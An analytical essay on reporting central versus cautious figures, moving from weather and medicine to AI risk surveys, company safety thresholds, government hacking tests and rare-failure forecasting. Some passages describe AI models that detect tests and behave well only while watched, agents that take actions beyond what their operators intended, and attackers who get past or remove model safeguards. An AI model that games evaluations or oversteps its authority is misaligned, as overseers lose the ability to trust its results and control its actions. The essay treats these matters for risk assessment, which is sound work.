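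Exaggerating the danger does not reliably solve this problem. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites evidence that people "decode" forecasts, discounting them because they believe forecasters have overstated the risk or mixed its severity into the probability. About 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death". They had many possible reasons for staying, so this doesn't prove they were discounting the warning. But a forecaster who secretly adds caution cannot know how much of it readers will discount.

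### Do ranges damage trust?

Officials sometimes withhold a range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments and one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total, that tested whether this fear is justified. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, another also saw a numerical range, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

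*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics. All three experiments in the table measured trust in the number on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Subject and participants | Estimate alone | With a range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, tigers or warming (1,122 people) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
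| Share of older patients needing hospital (10,519 people in 12 countries) | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| Daily deaths, current or forecast (2,309 people in the UK) | 4.12 | 4.23 | 3.76 |

The verbal statement reduced trust in the number in all three experiments. Only the 12-country experiment was large enough to detect a loss of trust in the number from the range, and that loss was 0.15 points. The range did not significantly affect trust in the people who produced the number in any of the experiments.

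The UK experiment on deaths comes closest to testing a published worst case. Some participants read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, with a range from 371 to 1,081. The upper figure was nearly twice the estimate, but it did not reduce trust or make the estimate seem more uncertain. Readers may have accepted the range because they barely noticed it, so the result is less reassuring than it looks.

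In October 2019, van der Bles and colleagues showed some BBC News readers an unemployment rate of "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" and others the rate alone. Those who saw the range rated the figure a quarter of a point more uncertain, but the range did not significantly affect their trust in the figure or the statisticians. However, the range was narrow, and these readers already trusted the statisticians.

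However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths than after seeing a single number.

People answered all these questions right after reading the figures, before they could learn what happened. The answers therefore don't show how a false alarm affects trust. LeClerc found the earlier evidence on that mixed, but later laboratory work is more encouraging. According to Joslyn and Savelli, numerical probabilities seem to counteract the harm that forecast errors and false alarms do to people's responses. But participants in such experiments see many forecasts and outcomes in quick succession, whereas the public may wait years between pandemic scenarios.

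### Best and worst cases in hospital

Doctors at the University of Wisconsin developed a conversation aid called Best Case/Worst Case for patients facing major surgery. The surgeon describes how each treatment might turn out and draws a simple diagram to help the patient compare them. Schwarze, Zelenski and colleagues (2020) adapted the aid in their paper *Best Case/Worst Case* for daily calls to families who could not visit relatives with COVID-19.

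*Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units* (Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes the introduction of a version of the tool at eight US trauma centres, where staff used it with more than 1,300 seriously injured older patients. Staff followed the method well and reported that it helped both them and the families, despite practical difficulties and some reluctance. The study examined whether hospitals could adopt the tool, so it does not establish whether families ended up with more accurate expectations or mistook the worst case for the likely one.

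The hospital tool relies mainly on stories, but doctors can also give survival times as best, typical and worst cases with a probability for each. Suppose the median survival for a cancer is 12 months and the monthly risk of death stays constant. About a tenth of patients will die within two months (the worst case), half will live between five and 24 months (the typical case), and a tenth will live more than 40 months (the best case). A patient who knows these proportions can prepare for the worst case and still know that it is unlikely. The weather experiments suggest writing the proportions out in words, but they tested students reading temperature forecasts, and patients facing death may read numbers differently.

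### Wording, order and display

A range seems to work better when the central estimate is given with it. In an experiment with 1,200 people, van der Bles and colleagues told some participants that unemployment had fallen "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)". They trusted the number about as much as people who saw 116,000 alone. Giving the range without the central figure lowered trust by about half a point out of seven. So did writing "±99,000", although a similar format did no significant harm in the next experiment, on migration. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, but readers also didn't learn from it that the figure was uncertain. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, the team got the best results when it called the figure an estimate and put the range beside it.

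Words are a poor substitute for the probability itself, because people have taken "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%. A percentage can also be misread unless the writer says what event it refers to. In a survey in Germany, most respondents thought a 30% chance of rain meant rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. For the snow in Jackson, a forecaster could write: "We expect about 2.5 inches. There is a 1 in 10 chance of more than 4 inches and a 1 in 10 chance of less than 1 inch."

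There is little evidence that changing the order helps. Putting the central temperature first did not prevent misreadings of the bracket, and the category 5 warning had its effect wherever it came in the sequence. Showing both extremes can also distort judgment. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product sales or a stock market index under a best-case or worst-case scenario. Seeing the opposite scenario as well changed their forecasts, although it described a separate future and should have had no bearing on them. The scenarios were descriptions rather than quantiles with stated probabilities, so the effect on a snowfall forecast may be different.

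If a chart is unavoidable, the best type depends on what readers need from it. *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* found that people substantially overestimated probabilities when charts summarised many simulations, and were least biased when the simulations were drawn as separate lines. But in the shipping exercise, separate lines made the forecast look more uncertain than other charts of the same data did. Asking readers which chart they find easiest is not a reliable way to choose, because in a study of climate graphics, people's answers to that question were largely unrelated to how well they had understood the graphics.

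## Central and cautious figures in current AI risk reports

A snowfall map from the US National Weather Service labels the high-end amount and gives the chance that more than that will fall. AI risk reports rarely give this much information about their figures. These reports include expert surveys, companies' assessments of their own models, government tests, scenarios and mathematical models. Some of their figures are central estimates and some are cautious, but many are not labelled as either.

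### One survey gives medians, another means

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel about AI. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of prediction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports each group's median answers to a survey about major harms, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

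Another question was about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts answered it for a slow-progress future, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a rapid-progress future, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
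|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute's headline was that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely. The medians differ by about that factor for 2050 and 2100, but by a factor of 12.5 for 2030. Like England's "central" allowance for heavy rain, the 10% figure is a central estimate within one scenario, in this case rapid progress. The experts' overall estimate would also depend on how likely rapid progress is.

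The answers about timing also assume that the event happens. Experts gave a 25% chance that the smaller kind of event would happen by 2031, if it happened at all. Combined with the 62% chance that it happens at all, this implies a probability of roughly 15% by 2031.

For cybercrime, the institute published both a central and a cautious figure. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts' median forecast for 2031 was $70 billion, and they gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. With both figures, a bank could plan for the higher one and still know the experts' central estimate.

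*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports mean estimates. The team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see the group's answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy.

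In its headline finding, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the mean probability of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of 24 AI risks if governments and organisations took no further measures against them. With practical, cost-effective measures, the mean stayed above 10% for five. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a "descriptive reference level" and warn that small changes in the definitions of harm could move a risk across it. The supplement describes one such change. After six experts tried out the questionnaire, the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, so fewer outcomes counted as catastrophic.

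For "dangerous capabilities", such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons, the experts' mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the survey measured the mean, not how much the experts disagreed, which was sharply. If six out of ten experts put the chance at 5%, two at 20% and two at 75%, the mean is 22% but the median is 5%. The mean is useful for estimating expected harm if all ten deserve equal weight, but it does not describe a typical expert's view.

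The count of 18 is also less certain than it looks. The mean for false information was 12.8%, with an interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, so another sample of experts might have given a mean below 10%. Readers also cannot combine the 18 probabilities. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Some categories also overlap, so an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

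The two surveys are hard to reconcile. The institute's experts implied a chance of about 15% by 2031 for an event that 50 deaths would be enough to qualify as. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability, 21.5% by 2030, to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. Part of the difference may come from reporting a mean, counting intangible harms and assuming no new safety measures. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Anyone who quotes one of these figures as "what experts think" should at least state the question asked and the type of average used.

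### When a company "cannot rule out" a danger

AI companies seldom publish a probability that their models will cause a disaster. Instead, they decide whether a model has reached a threshold of dangerous capability and choose safeguards to match. Anthropic sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at this threshold needs the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters on dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft. Under the policy in force in 2025, Anthropic also had to use these safeguards if it had not yet established that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

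In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model was clearly better than its predecessor at tasks related to weapons, and some outside testers found it unlike any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed the safeguards, but could not rule it out. It called them a precautionary measure and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

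"Cannot rule out" is a cautious judgement with no stated probability. If a company rules out a danger only when it thinks the chance is below 5%, the phrase covers everything from 5% to near certainty. The judgement also depends on the quality of the tests. A company with poor tests may be unable to rule out a danger that better tests would show to be unlikely, much as an aircraft engineer with few specimens must assume a lower strength for an alloy.

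The rule makes sense for deciding whether to turn on safeguards. Anthropic expected moderate extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests, which are minor compared with helping someone make a weapon. If leaving out necessary safeguards is 99 times as bad as using unnecessary ones, a company should use them whenever there is more than a 1% chance they are needed. But a government comparing two companies would learn little from the fact that neither could rule out the same danger.

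Readers can find it hard to distinguish a model that has reached a threshold from one that is treated as if it had. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how the company told the two apart. The question remained relevant in September 2026, when Anthropic published the system card (the safety report released with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. In it, the company treated the model as having reached the threshold for help with non-novel chemical and biological weapons.

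Companies can publish central figures too, as Anthropic did in an earlier system card, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It asked 16 of its staff how much the model had increased their productivity. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. The card gave all four numbers, so readers could see that a few very high answers had raised the mean. None of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. This result helped Anthropic judge whether the model had reached a separate threshold for automating AI research.

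OpenAI used the same wording for hacking. Its "Critical" level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Before releasing its Astra model in 2026, the company strengthened its safeguards and reported that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. Readers who had taken "cannot rule out" to mean "unlikely" would have been misled.

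### The safety margin in the EU code

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code or in another suitable way. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to the most advanced models, those that pose "systemic risk". Companies that sign it must define levels of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and decide which levels are acceptable. They must include a safety margin when they compare a model with these levels.

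The EU code requires the safety margin to be appropriate to the risk and to allow for the possibility that a model becomes more capable after the assessment, that testers fail to bring out its full abilities, or that users get around its safeguards. It gives no minimum size, percentile or formula, so each company decides how large its margin should be. Structural engineers also start from a list of uncertainties, but they measure each one and combine them into a factor such as 1.5.

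Companies can also apply the margin for error to either the limit or the model's score. Suppose a model becomes unacceptable when it completes 80% of a set of dangerous tasks, the company allows ten percentage points for error, and the model scores 65%. The company could lower the limit to 70% and report the actual score, or keep the limit at 80% and report an adjusted score of 75%. The model passes either way, but only the first method shows readers how it performed. If the company did both, it would count the margin twice and reject the model, because 75% is above 70%.

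METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, published a template to help companies apply the code. It calls for "appropriate safety margins" but lets companies decide how large they should be. Under the code, companies should also generally use the most advanced safety methods available, unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with simpler ones. Like Anthropic's policy, the code calls for more protection when the risk is uncertain.

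### A hacking test without safeguards

Testers can also build caution into the conditions of an experiment. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute described an attack on a simulated company network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what the models would do in ordinary public use. The simulation had no security team to stop the attack, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

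Other conditions made the attack harder. The network had strong security controls and, unlike in earlier tests, the institute had not deliberately left a way in. The models also worked without human help. The result is therefore cautious as an estimate of what an ordinary customer could do to a similar company. It may be much closer to a central estimate for an attacker who has bypassed the safeguards and chosen a company with nobody monitoring for attacks. Nobody has estimated the probability of this combination of conditions.

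Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest, which the headline used, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost $50. On average, the fastest of 12 runs is at about the 8th percentile of possible times. It is a useful cautious figure for a security team planning for how quickly it might have to react, but a poor guide to how long an attack usually takes. The article gave both times, but a reader who saw only the headline would have underestimated the typical time by a factor of about three.

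After 12 successes in 12 runs, the institute can be 95% confident that the model's success rate under these conditions is at least 78%, because a model with a 78% success rate would have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished, but its rate would be lower if the institute counted unfinished runs as failures, as bank supervisors do with missing daily results.

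In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier network. It reported that the model completed the attack in 3 out of 10 attempts and finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The institute also charted the highest and lowest results. This is a good format for capability tests because readers can see both a model's typical performance and its best.

### No significant difference, or up to 2.6 times the success rate

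The same distinction matters when an experiment finds little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help beginners with laboratory work related to making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. As in the hacking test, the models did not have their usual safety filters.

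Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues concluded that the AI models had not substantially increased the number of beginners who completed the work. The central estimate supports this, but the interval is too wide to exclude a substantial increase. With only nine successes in total, a small effect would have been almost impossible to detect. The researchers therefore combined results from all five tasks in a second, unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at least a little was 86%.

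A safety report could accurately describe this result as "no significant difference", "probably a modest benefit" or "up to 2.6 times the success rate". Someone deciding whether to restrict a model should see all three. The upper figure covers only the uncertainty in this experiment, which used models from mid-2025, so it is not a cautious estimate for the much more capable models of late 2026.

Tests on computers have shown a larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These figures are odds ratios. The share of right answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. Answering questions is also different from growing cells in a laboratory, so the result is not an upper bound for the effect on laboratory work. A cautious assessor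 might still rely on the computer tests, but should explain why.

### AI 2027: the most likely year and the median

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than any human by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone around 2030. Many readers took the year in the title as the authors' forecast.

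The authors later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, for the arrival of human-level AI. Their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 when the scenario came out, and in November 2025 he put it at around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that he had delayed his timeline. The delay was about two years from his 2028 median, rather than three years from the 2027 in the title.

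The most likely date for an event (the mode) can be much earlier than the median date when the event might happen soon but could also take decades. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster's median for human-level AI was five years away, and the waiting time followed a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale. The mode would be late 2027, but the chance of human-level AI by then would be only 21%. For a government that fears being unprepared, 2027 is therefore a cautious date, even though it is also the most likely one.

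A detailed scenario is also less likely than any single event in it. Human-level AI could arrive in 2027 without the political crisis or the spying in the story. Those details help readers think through how events might unfold, but people can easily quote the date in the title without them. A subtitle such as "our most likely year; our medians are later" would have prevented much of the confusion.

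### Models that give a range of risk

Some researchers try to calculate AI risks the way nuclear engineers calculate theirs, by estimating the chance of each step towards an accident. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes that assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, because precise probabilities would be unjustified for events that have never happened. It also recommends leaving a wide margin for dangers that nobody has foreseen.

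Bands avoid false precision, but caution can still compound when assessors combine them. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10% given the steps before it. The probability of all three is between one in a million and one in a thousand. Using the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale gives about 1 in 32,000. An assessor who takes the top of each band to be safe reports a risk about 32 times higher, before adding any buffer.

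Other models produce a full distribution, from which analysts can take both a median and a high percentile. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They break the risk into factors such as the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. Experts estimate how AI changes each factor, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates by drawing values at random many times. This avoids the mistake of treating the product of four 95th percentiles as a 95th percentile.

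The simulation still needs an assumption about how the factors are related. A more capable AI model might attract more attackers and also make each attack more likely to succeed. Suppose the four factors are lognormal, each with a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. If they are independent, the 95th percentile of the total damage is 27 times the median. If they always rise and fall together, it is about 720 times the median. The median is the same in both cases, so a reader who saw only the median would not know how much the assumption mattered.

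## Which conventions could be used for AI risk

AI risks range from chatbots' daily wrong answers to human extinction, and no single convention suits all of them. Five questions help show whether a convention from another field would work for a particular risk. Do analysts have a usable probability distribution? Can later outcomes show that the figure was wrong? Does the threat adapt to precautions? Is the figure used for a named decision? Can readers still see the central estimate?

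| Convention | Distribution | Check against outcomes | Adapting threats | Decision it serves | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk and expected shortfall | From frequent, logged failures | Within months | Handles them badly | Reserves and operating limits | Hidden unless added |
| Engineering tolerance limits | From repeated tests | By testing again | Handles them badly | Approving one version of a system | Hidden unless added |
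| Paired estimates | From data or expert judgement | Slow for rare events | Needs frequent updates | Weighing costs against benefits | Always visible |
| Reasonable worst case | Not required | Rarely possible | Needs frequent rewriting | Emergency planning | Usually missing |

### What a cautious probability means

Analysts can take a high percentile of the cost of a flood because that cost can be small or large. They would learn almost nothing from a high percentile of the losses from a one-off event that either happens or doesn't, such as human extinction. The 95th percentile of the number of people killed would be zero if the probability of extinction were 4.9%, and everyone if it were 5.1%.

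Experts can still disagree about the probability, and a "cautious" probability comes from the high end of their estimates. Suppose nine of ten experts put the chance of extinction at 1% and the other puts it at 50%. The median is 1%, the mean is 5.9% and the highest estimate is 50%. The 1% and the 50% are estimates for the same outcome, and the 50% is higher only because one expert is more worried.

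There is a good argument that a decision-maker needs only the mean. If each of the ten is equally likely to be right, the chance of extinction is 5.9%, the same as if they had all said 5.9%. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100 units. A precaution that removes the risk and costs three units is worth buying, because it avoids an expected loss of 5.9 units. A government that used the 50% figure would be willing to pay up to 50 units for the same benefit. Nichols and Zeckhauser objected to upper bounds on cancer risk for this reason.

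The disagreement matters, however, if the government can learn more before it acts. Suppose a study could show who was right. It has a 90% chance of supporting the nine experts. The government would then skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of one unit. Otherwise it would pay three units for the precaution. The average cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.2 units, compared with three for buying the precaution now, so the study is worth up to 1.8 units. If all ten experts had said 5.9%, the study would have had no disagreement to settle.

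Disagreement also matters when the same kind of event can happen many times. Suppose the ten experts instead judge the chance that an AI agent will cause a serious outage at each of 100 similar companies. The expected number of outages is 5.9 whether the experts agree or not. If they agree and the outages are independent, more than 20 outages are extremely unlikely. If they are split nine to one, there is a 10% chance of about 50 outages, which matters to anyone deciding how many emergency technicians to train.

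The mean also depends on the weight given to each expert. If the tenth expert counts for half as much as each of the others, the mean falls from 5.9% to 3.6%. A decision-maker who accepts the weights can use the mean for a single choice between acting and not acting. For choices about research, timing or emergency capacity, the full list of answers is more useful than the mean or a single cautious probability.

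### Value-at-risk for everyday failures

Value-at-risk suits failures that a company counts every day. Suppose an AI service handles a million requests a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the service should average 100 dangerous answers a day and exceed 124 on about one day in a hundred. The operator could investigate each day with more than 124 and count those days over a year, as supervisors do in the Basel backtest.

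In practice the failures would probably cluster. Someone who discovers a way round a model's safeguards can share it online within hours, and thousands of people may use it. A limit based on quiet months would then be too low, as many banks' limits were in 2007.

The models also change faster than the record of failures grows. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Parliament in September 2026 that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were substantially above that trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). At a five-month doubling time, the length grows more than fivefold in a year, so a year of failures may come from several very different models.

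Someone also has to collect reports of failures. Narayan's statement followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute all reported that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. Voluntary reports show that such actions happen but not how often. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI.

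Even perfect records would be of little help with rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of *n* years without one is 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% after 299 years. Until then, nobody could reject the 1% figure as too high at the usual 5% level. For a yearly risk of 10%, 29 years would be enough. A catastrophe in the first year would be strong evidence that 1% was too low, but if it was extinction, nobody would be left to correct the figure.

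### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

A developer might test a model on 1,000 questions before it answers billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating the failures that such a test is too small to show. A model's answers vary, so a question that it refuses nearly every time may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous answer. The method gets more information from the test than a count of failures by measuring that chance for each question and examining how quickly it rises among the ten questions where it is highest.

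They then extend the pattern using a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Suppose the worst question in 100 produces a dangerous answer once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

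| Number of questions | Exponent | Chance that the worst question works on one try |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would very probably see no failure. But the forecast is that someone with 100,000 questions would have one that produced a failure about once in 60 tries.

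Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the worst question 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A tenfold error is large for a hospital planner, but a forecast with that error is still quite informative for a developer who would otherwise have recorded "no failures".

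These forecasts still need a label, because even a perfect one would not be an upper bound. The method estimates the risk level that only one question in *n* should exceed. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that if people then ask *n* questions, the worst of them has about a 63% chance of exceeding that level.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found that the method usually overpredicts, which is the safer mistake, but can underpredict when the test misses a rare type of failure. Suppose one question in 30,000 exposes a weakness that no other question does. A test of 1,000 questions has a 97% chance of missing such a question, while 100,000 real questions have a 96% chance of including one.

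The researchers propose training models to fail in more predictable ways. The simplest version often made models predictable by making them fail more, so the researchers blocked the parts of the training that would have raised the risk. They then tried the modified training on a language model guarding a password and on a program navigating a grid with hazards. Forecasts became substantially more accurate, and neither system got worse at its main task.

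Other researchers are trying to measure small failure rates with fewer samples. One technique, importance sampling, draws likely failures more often than ordinary sampling would, then adjusts the estimated rate to account for this. *Predicting rare LLM failures* cites a finding that importance sampling was 10 to 20 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, and reports a method that does significantly better.

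Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions resemble those asked in real use and that attackers do not adapt. The first assumption is reasonable for a developer who samples questions from a trial with ordinary users. Neither assumption is safe when the users are criminals who study which recent attacks worked.

### Tolerance limits and attackers

The 95/95 rule for nuclear reactors would suit a fixed model that performs a fixed task with fixed tools. A tester could run the same simulated attack 59 times and report the most damage any run caused, with 95% confidence that this figure was at or above the 95th percentile. A company could then plan its defences around that figure. The figure would no longer apply once the developer updated the model or someone connected it to better software.

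Deliberate misuse is a harder problem, because attackers look for the weakest point. Suppose one in 1,000 ways of phrasing a request gets past a model's safeguards. An ordinary user will rarely find one, but an attacker who tries 1,000 phrasings at random has a 63% chance of success. A second attacker who copies the successful phrasing needs only one try. A percentile calculated from random requests doesn't measure the risk from either attacker.

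Some attackers can remove the safeguards altogether. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, cites research in which such models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests before researchers removed their safeguards and about 95% afterwards. A tolerance limit for the original model would not apply to the altered one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, recommends that testers retrain open models for harmful purposes before release to find out what the models could do.

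Casper, Mindermann and Galeev (2026) also call for tests that work even if a model can detect that it is being tested and may perform below its abilities. Such detection undermines the statistics. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 5% of ordinary uses. If it behaves the same way in tests, the chance of 59 runs without dangerous behaviour is 4.8%. If it detects nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, the chance rises to 74%. If it detects every test and behaves well in all of them, no number of runs will reveal the problem. Testers then need other evidence, such as records of the model's behaviour in real use.

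### Paired estimates and false precision

Of these conventions, a central estimate with an upper figure beside it requires the least data, because experts can supply both numbers when no record exists, as several AI surveys have shown. But experts' numbers can look more precise than they are. A House of Lords Library briefing describes the likelihood and impact of losing control of AI as uncertain. Replacing that description with, say, "median 2.3%, 95th percentile 14.7%" would suggest more precision without adding any evidence.

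Rounding the figures and describing their source would remove much of the false precision. Readers of "about 2%, with two of the 40 experts above 15%" can see that the numbers are opinions and roughly how far they differ. An institution can also test its experts on questions that will soon be answered, such as how many AI incidents will occur in the next three months. If many more than 5% of the outcomes exceed an expert's 95th percentile estimates, that expert's upper figures for longer-term risks are probably too low as well.

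Describing likelihood in words does not avoid the problem, because the same range can be given conflicting labels. The UK government's guide to its 2026 risk register describes a 5–25% likelihood as "high". Infosecurity Magazine's report on the register, *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, described the same band as "highly unlikely". Giving the percentages lets readers ignore both labels.

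Officials who refuse to give a number still have to judge the risk. If they reject a £10 million precaution as not worth the money, they are treating the expected harm it would prevent as less than £10 million. Writing down the probability behind that choice lets other people dispute it.

### An Australian test of the British method

In 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, applied the UK's method of national risk assessment to AI. Its researchers asked 64 experts in fields such as AI, public policy, cybersecurity and law to judge five threats. The experts first estimated how likely each threat was, within five years, to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia, meaning more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or costs above A$20 million. They then judged how severe the harm would be if it happened.

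| Threat | Experts who thought moderate harm at least 55% likely | Experts who expected "significant" harm or worse if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that make errors or invent results | 71% | 48% |
| Agents that exceed their authority | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 67% |
| Wider access to dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control of an AI system | 18% | 74% |

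"Significant" harm started at 41 deaths or A$200 million. For loss of control, 54% of the experts chose the highest level, "catastrophic", which started at 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. The experts therefore considered loss of control both the least likely threat and the most severe, which a single ranking would have hidden.

The Australian article *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) puts the chance of loss of control at 10–20% over five years and calls it comparable to a pandemic in the UK's assessment, in both likelihood and consequence. But the UK figure is the chance of a specific, severe scenario, while the Australian one is the chance of any harm above the moderate threshold. If half of all such incidents were catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophic one would be 5–10%. That is within the 5–25% band for the UK's pandemic scenario, so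 the comparison of likelihoods may still hold.

The comparison of consequences is weaker because the top level of the Australian scale has no upper limit. An AI disaster that killed 1,500 people would receive the same score as one that killed 750,000, the number of deaths in the UK's old influenza scenario. Good Ancestors was also campaigning for an Australian AI law, so it would be useful for a government to repeat the exercise with a different panel as a check. Even so, the study shows that experts can place AI threats on a national risk scale without a long record of disasters.

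### Why the UK gives AI no score

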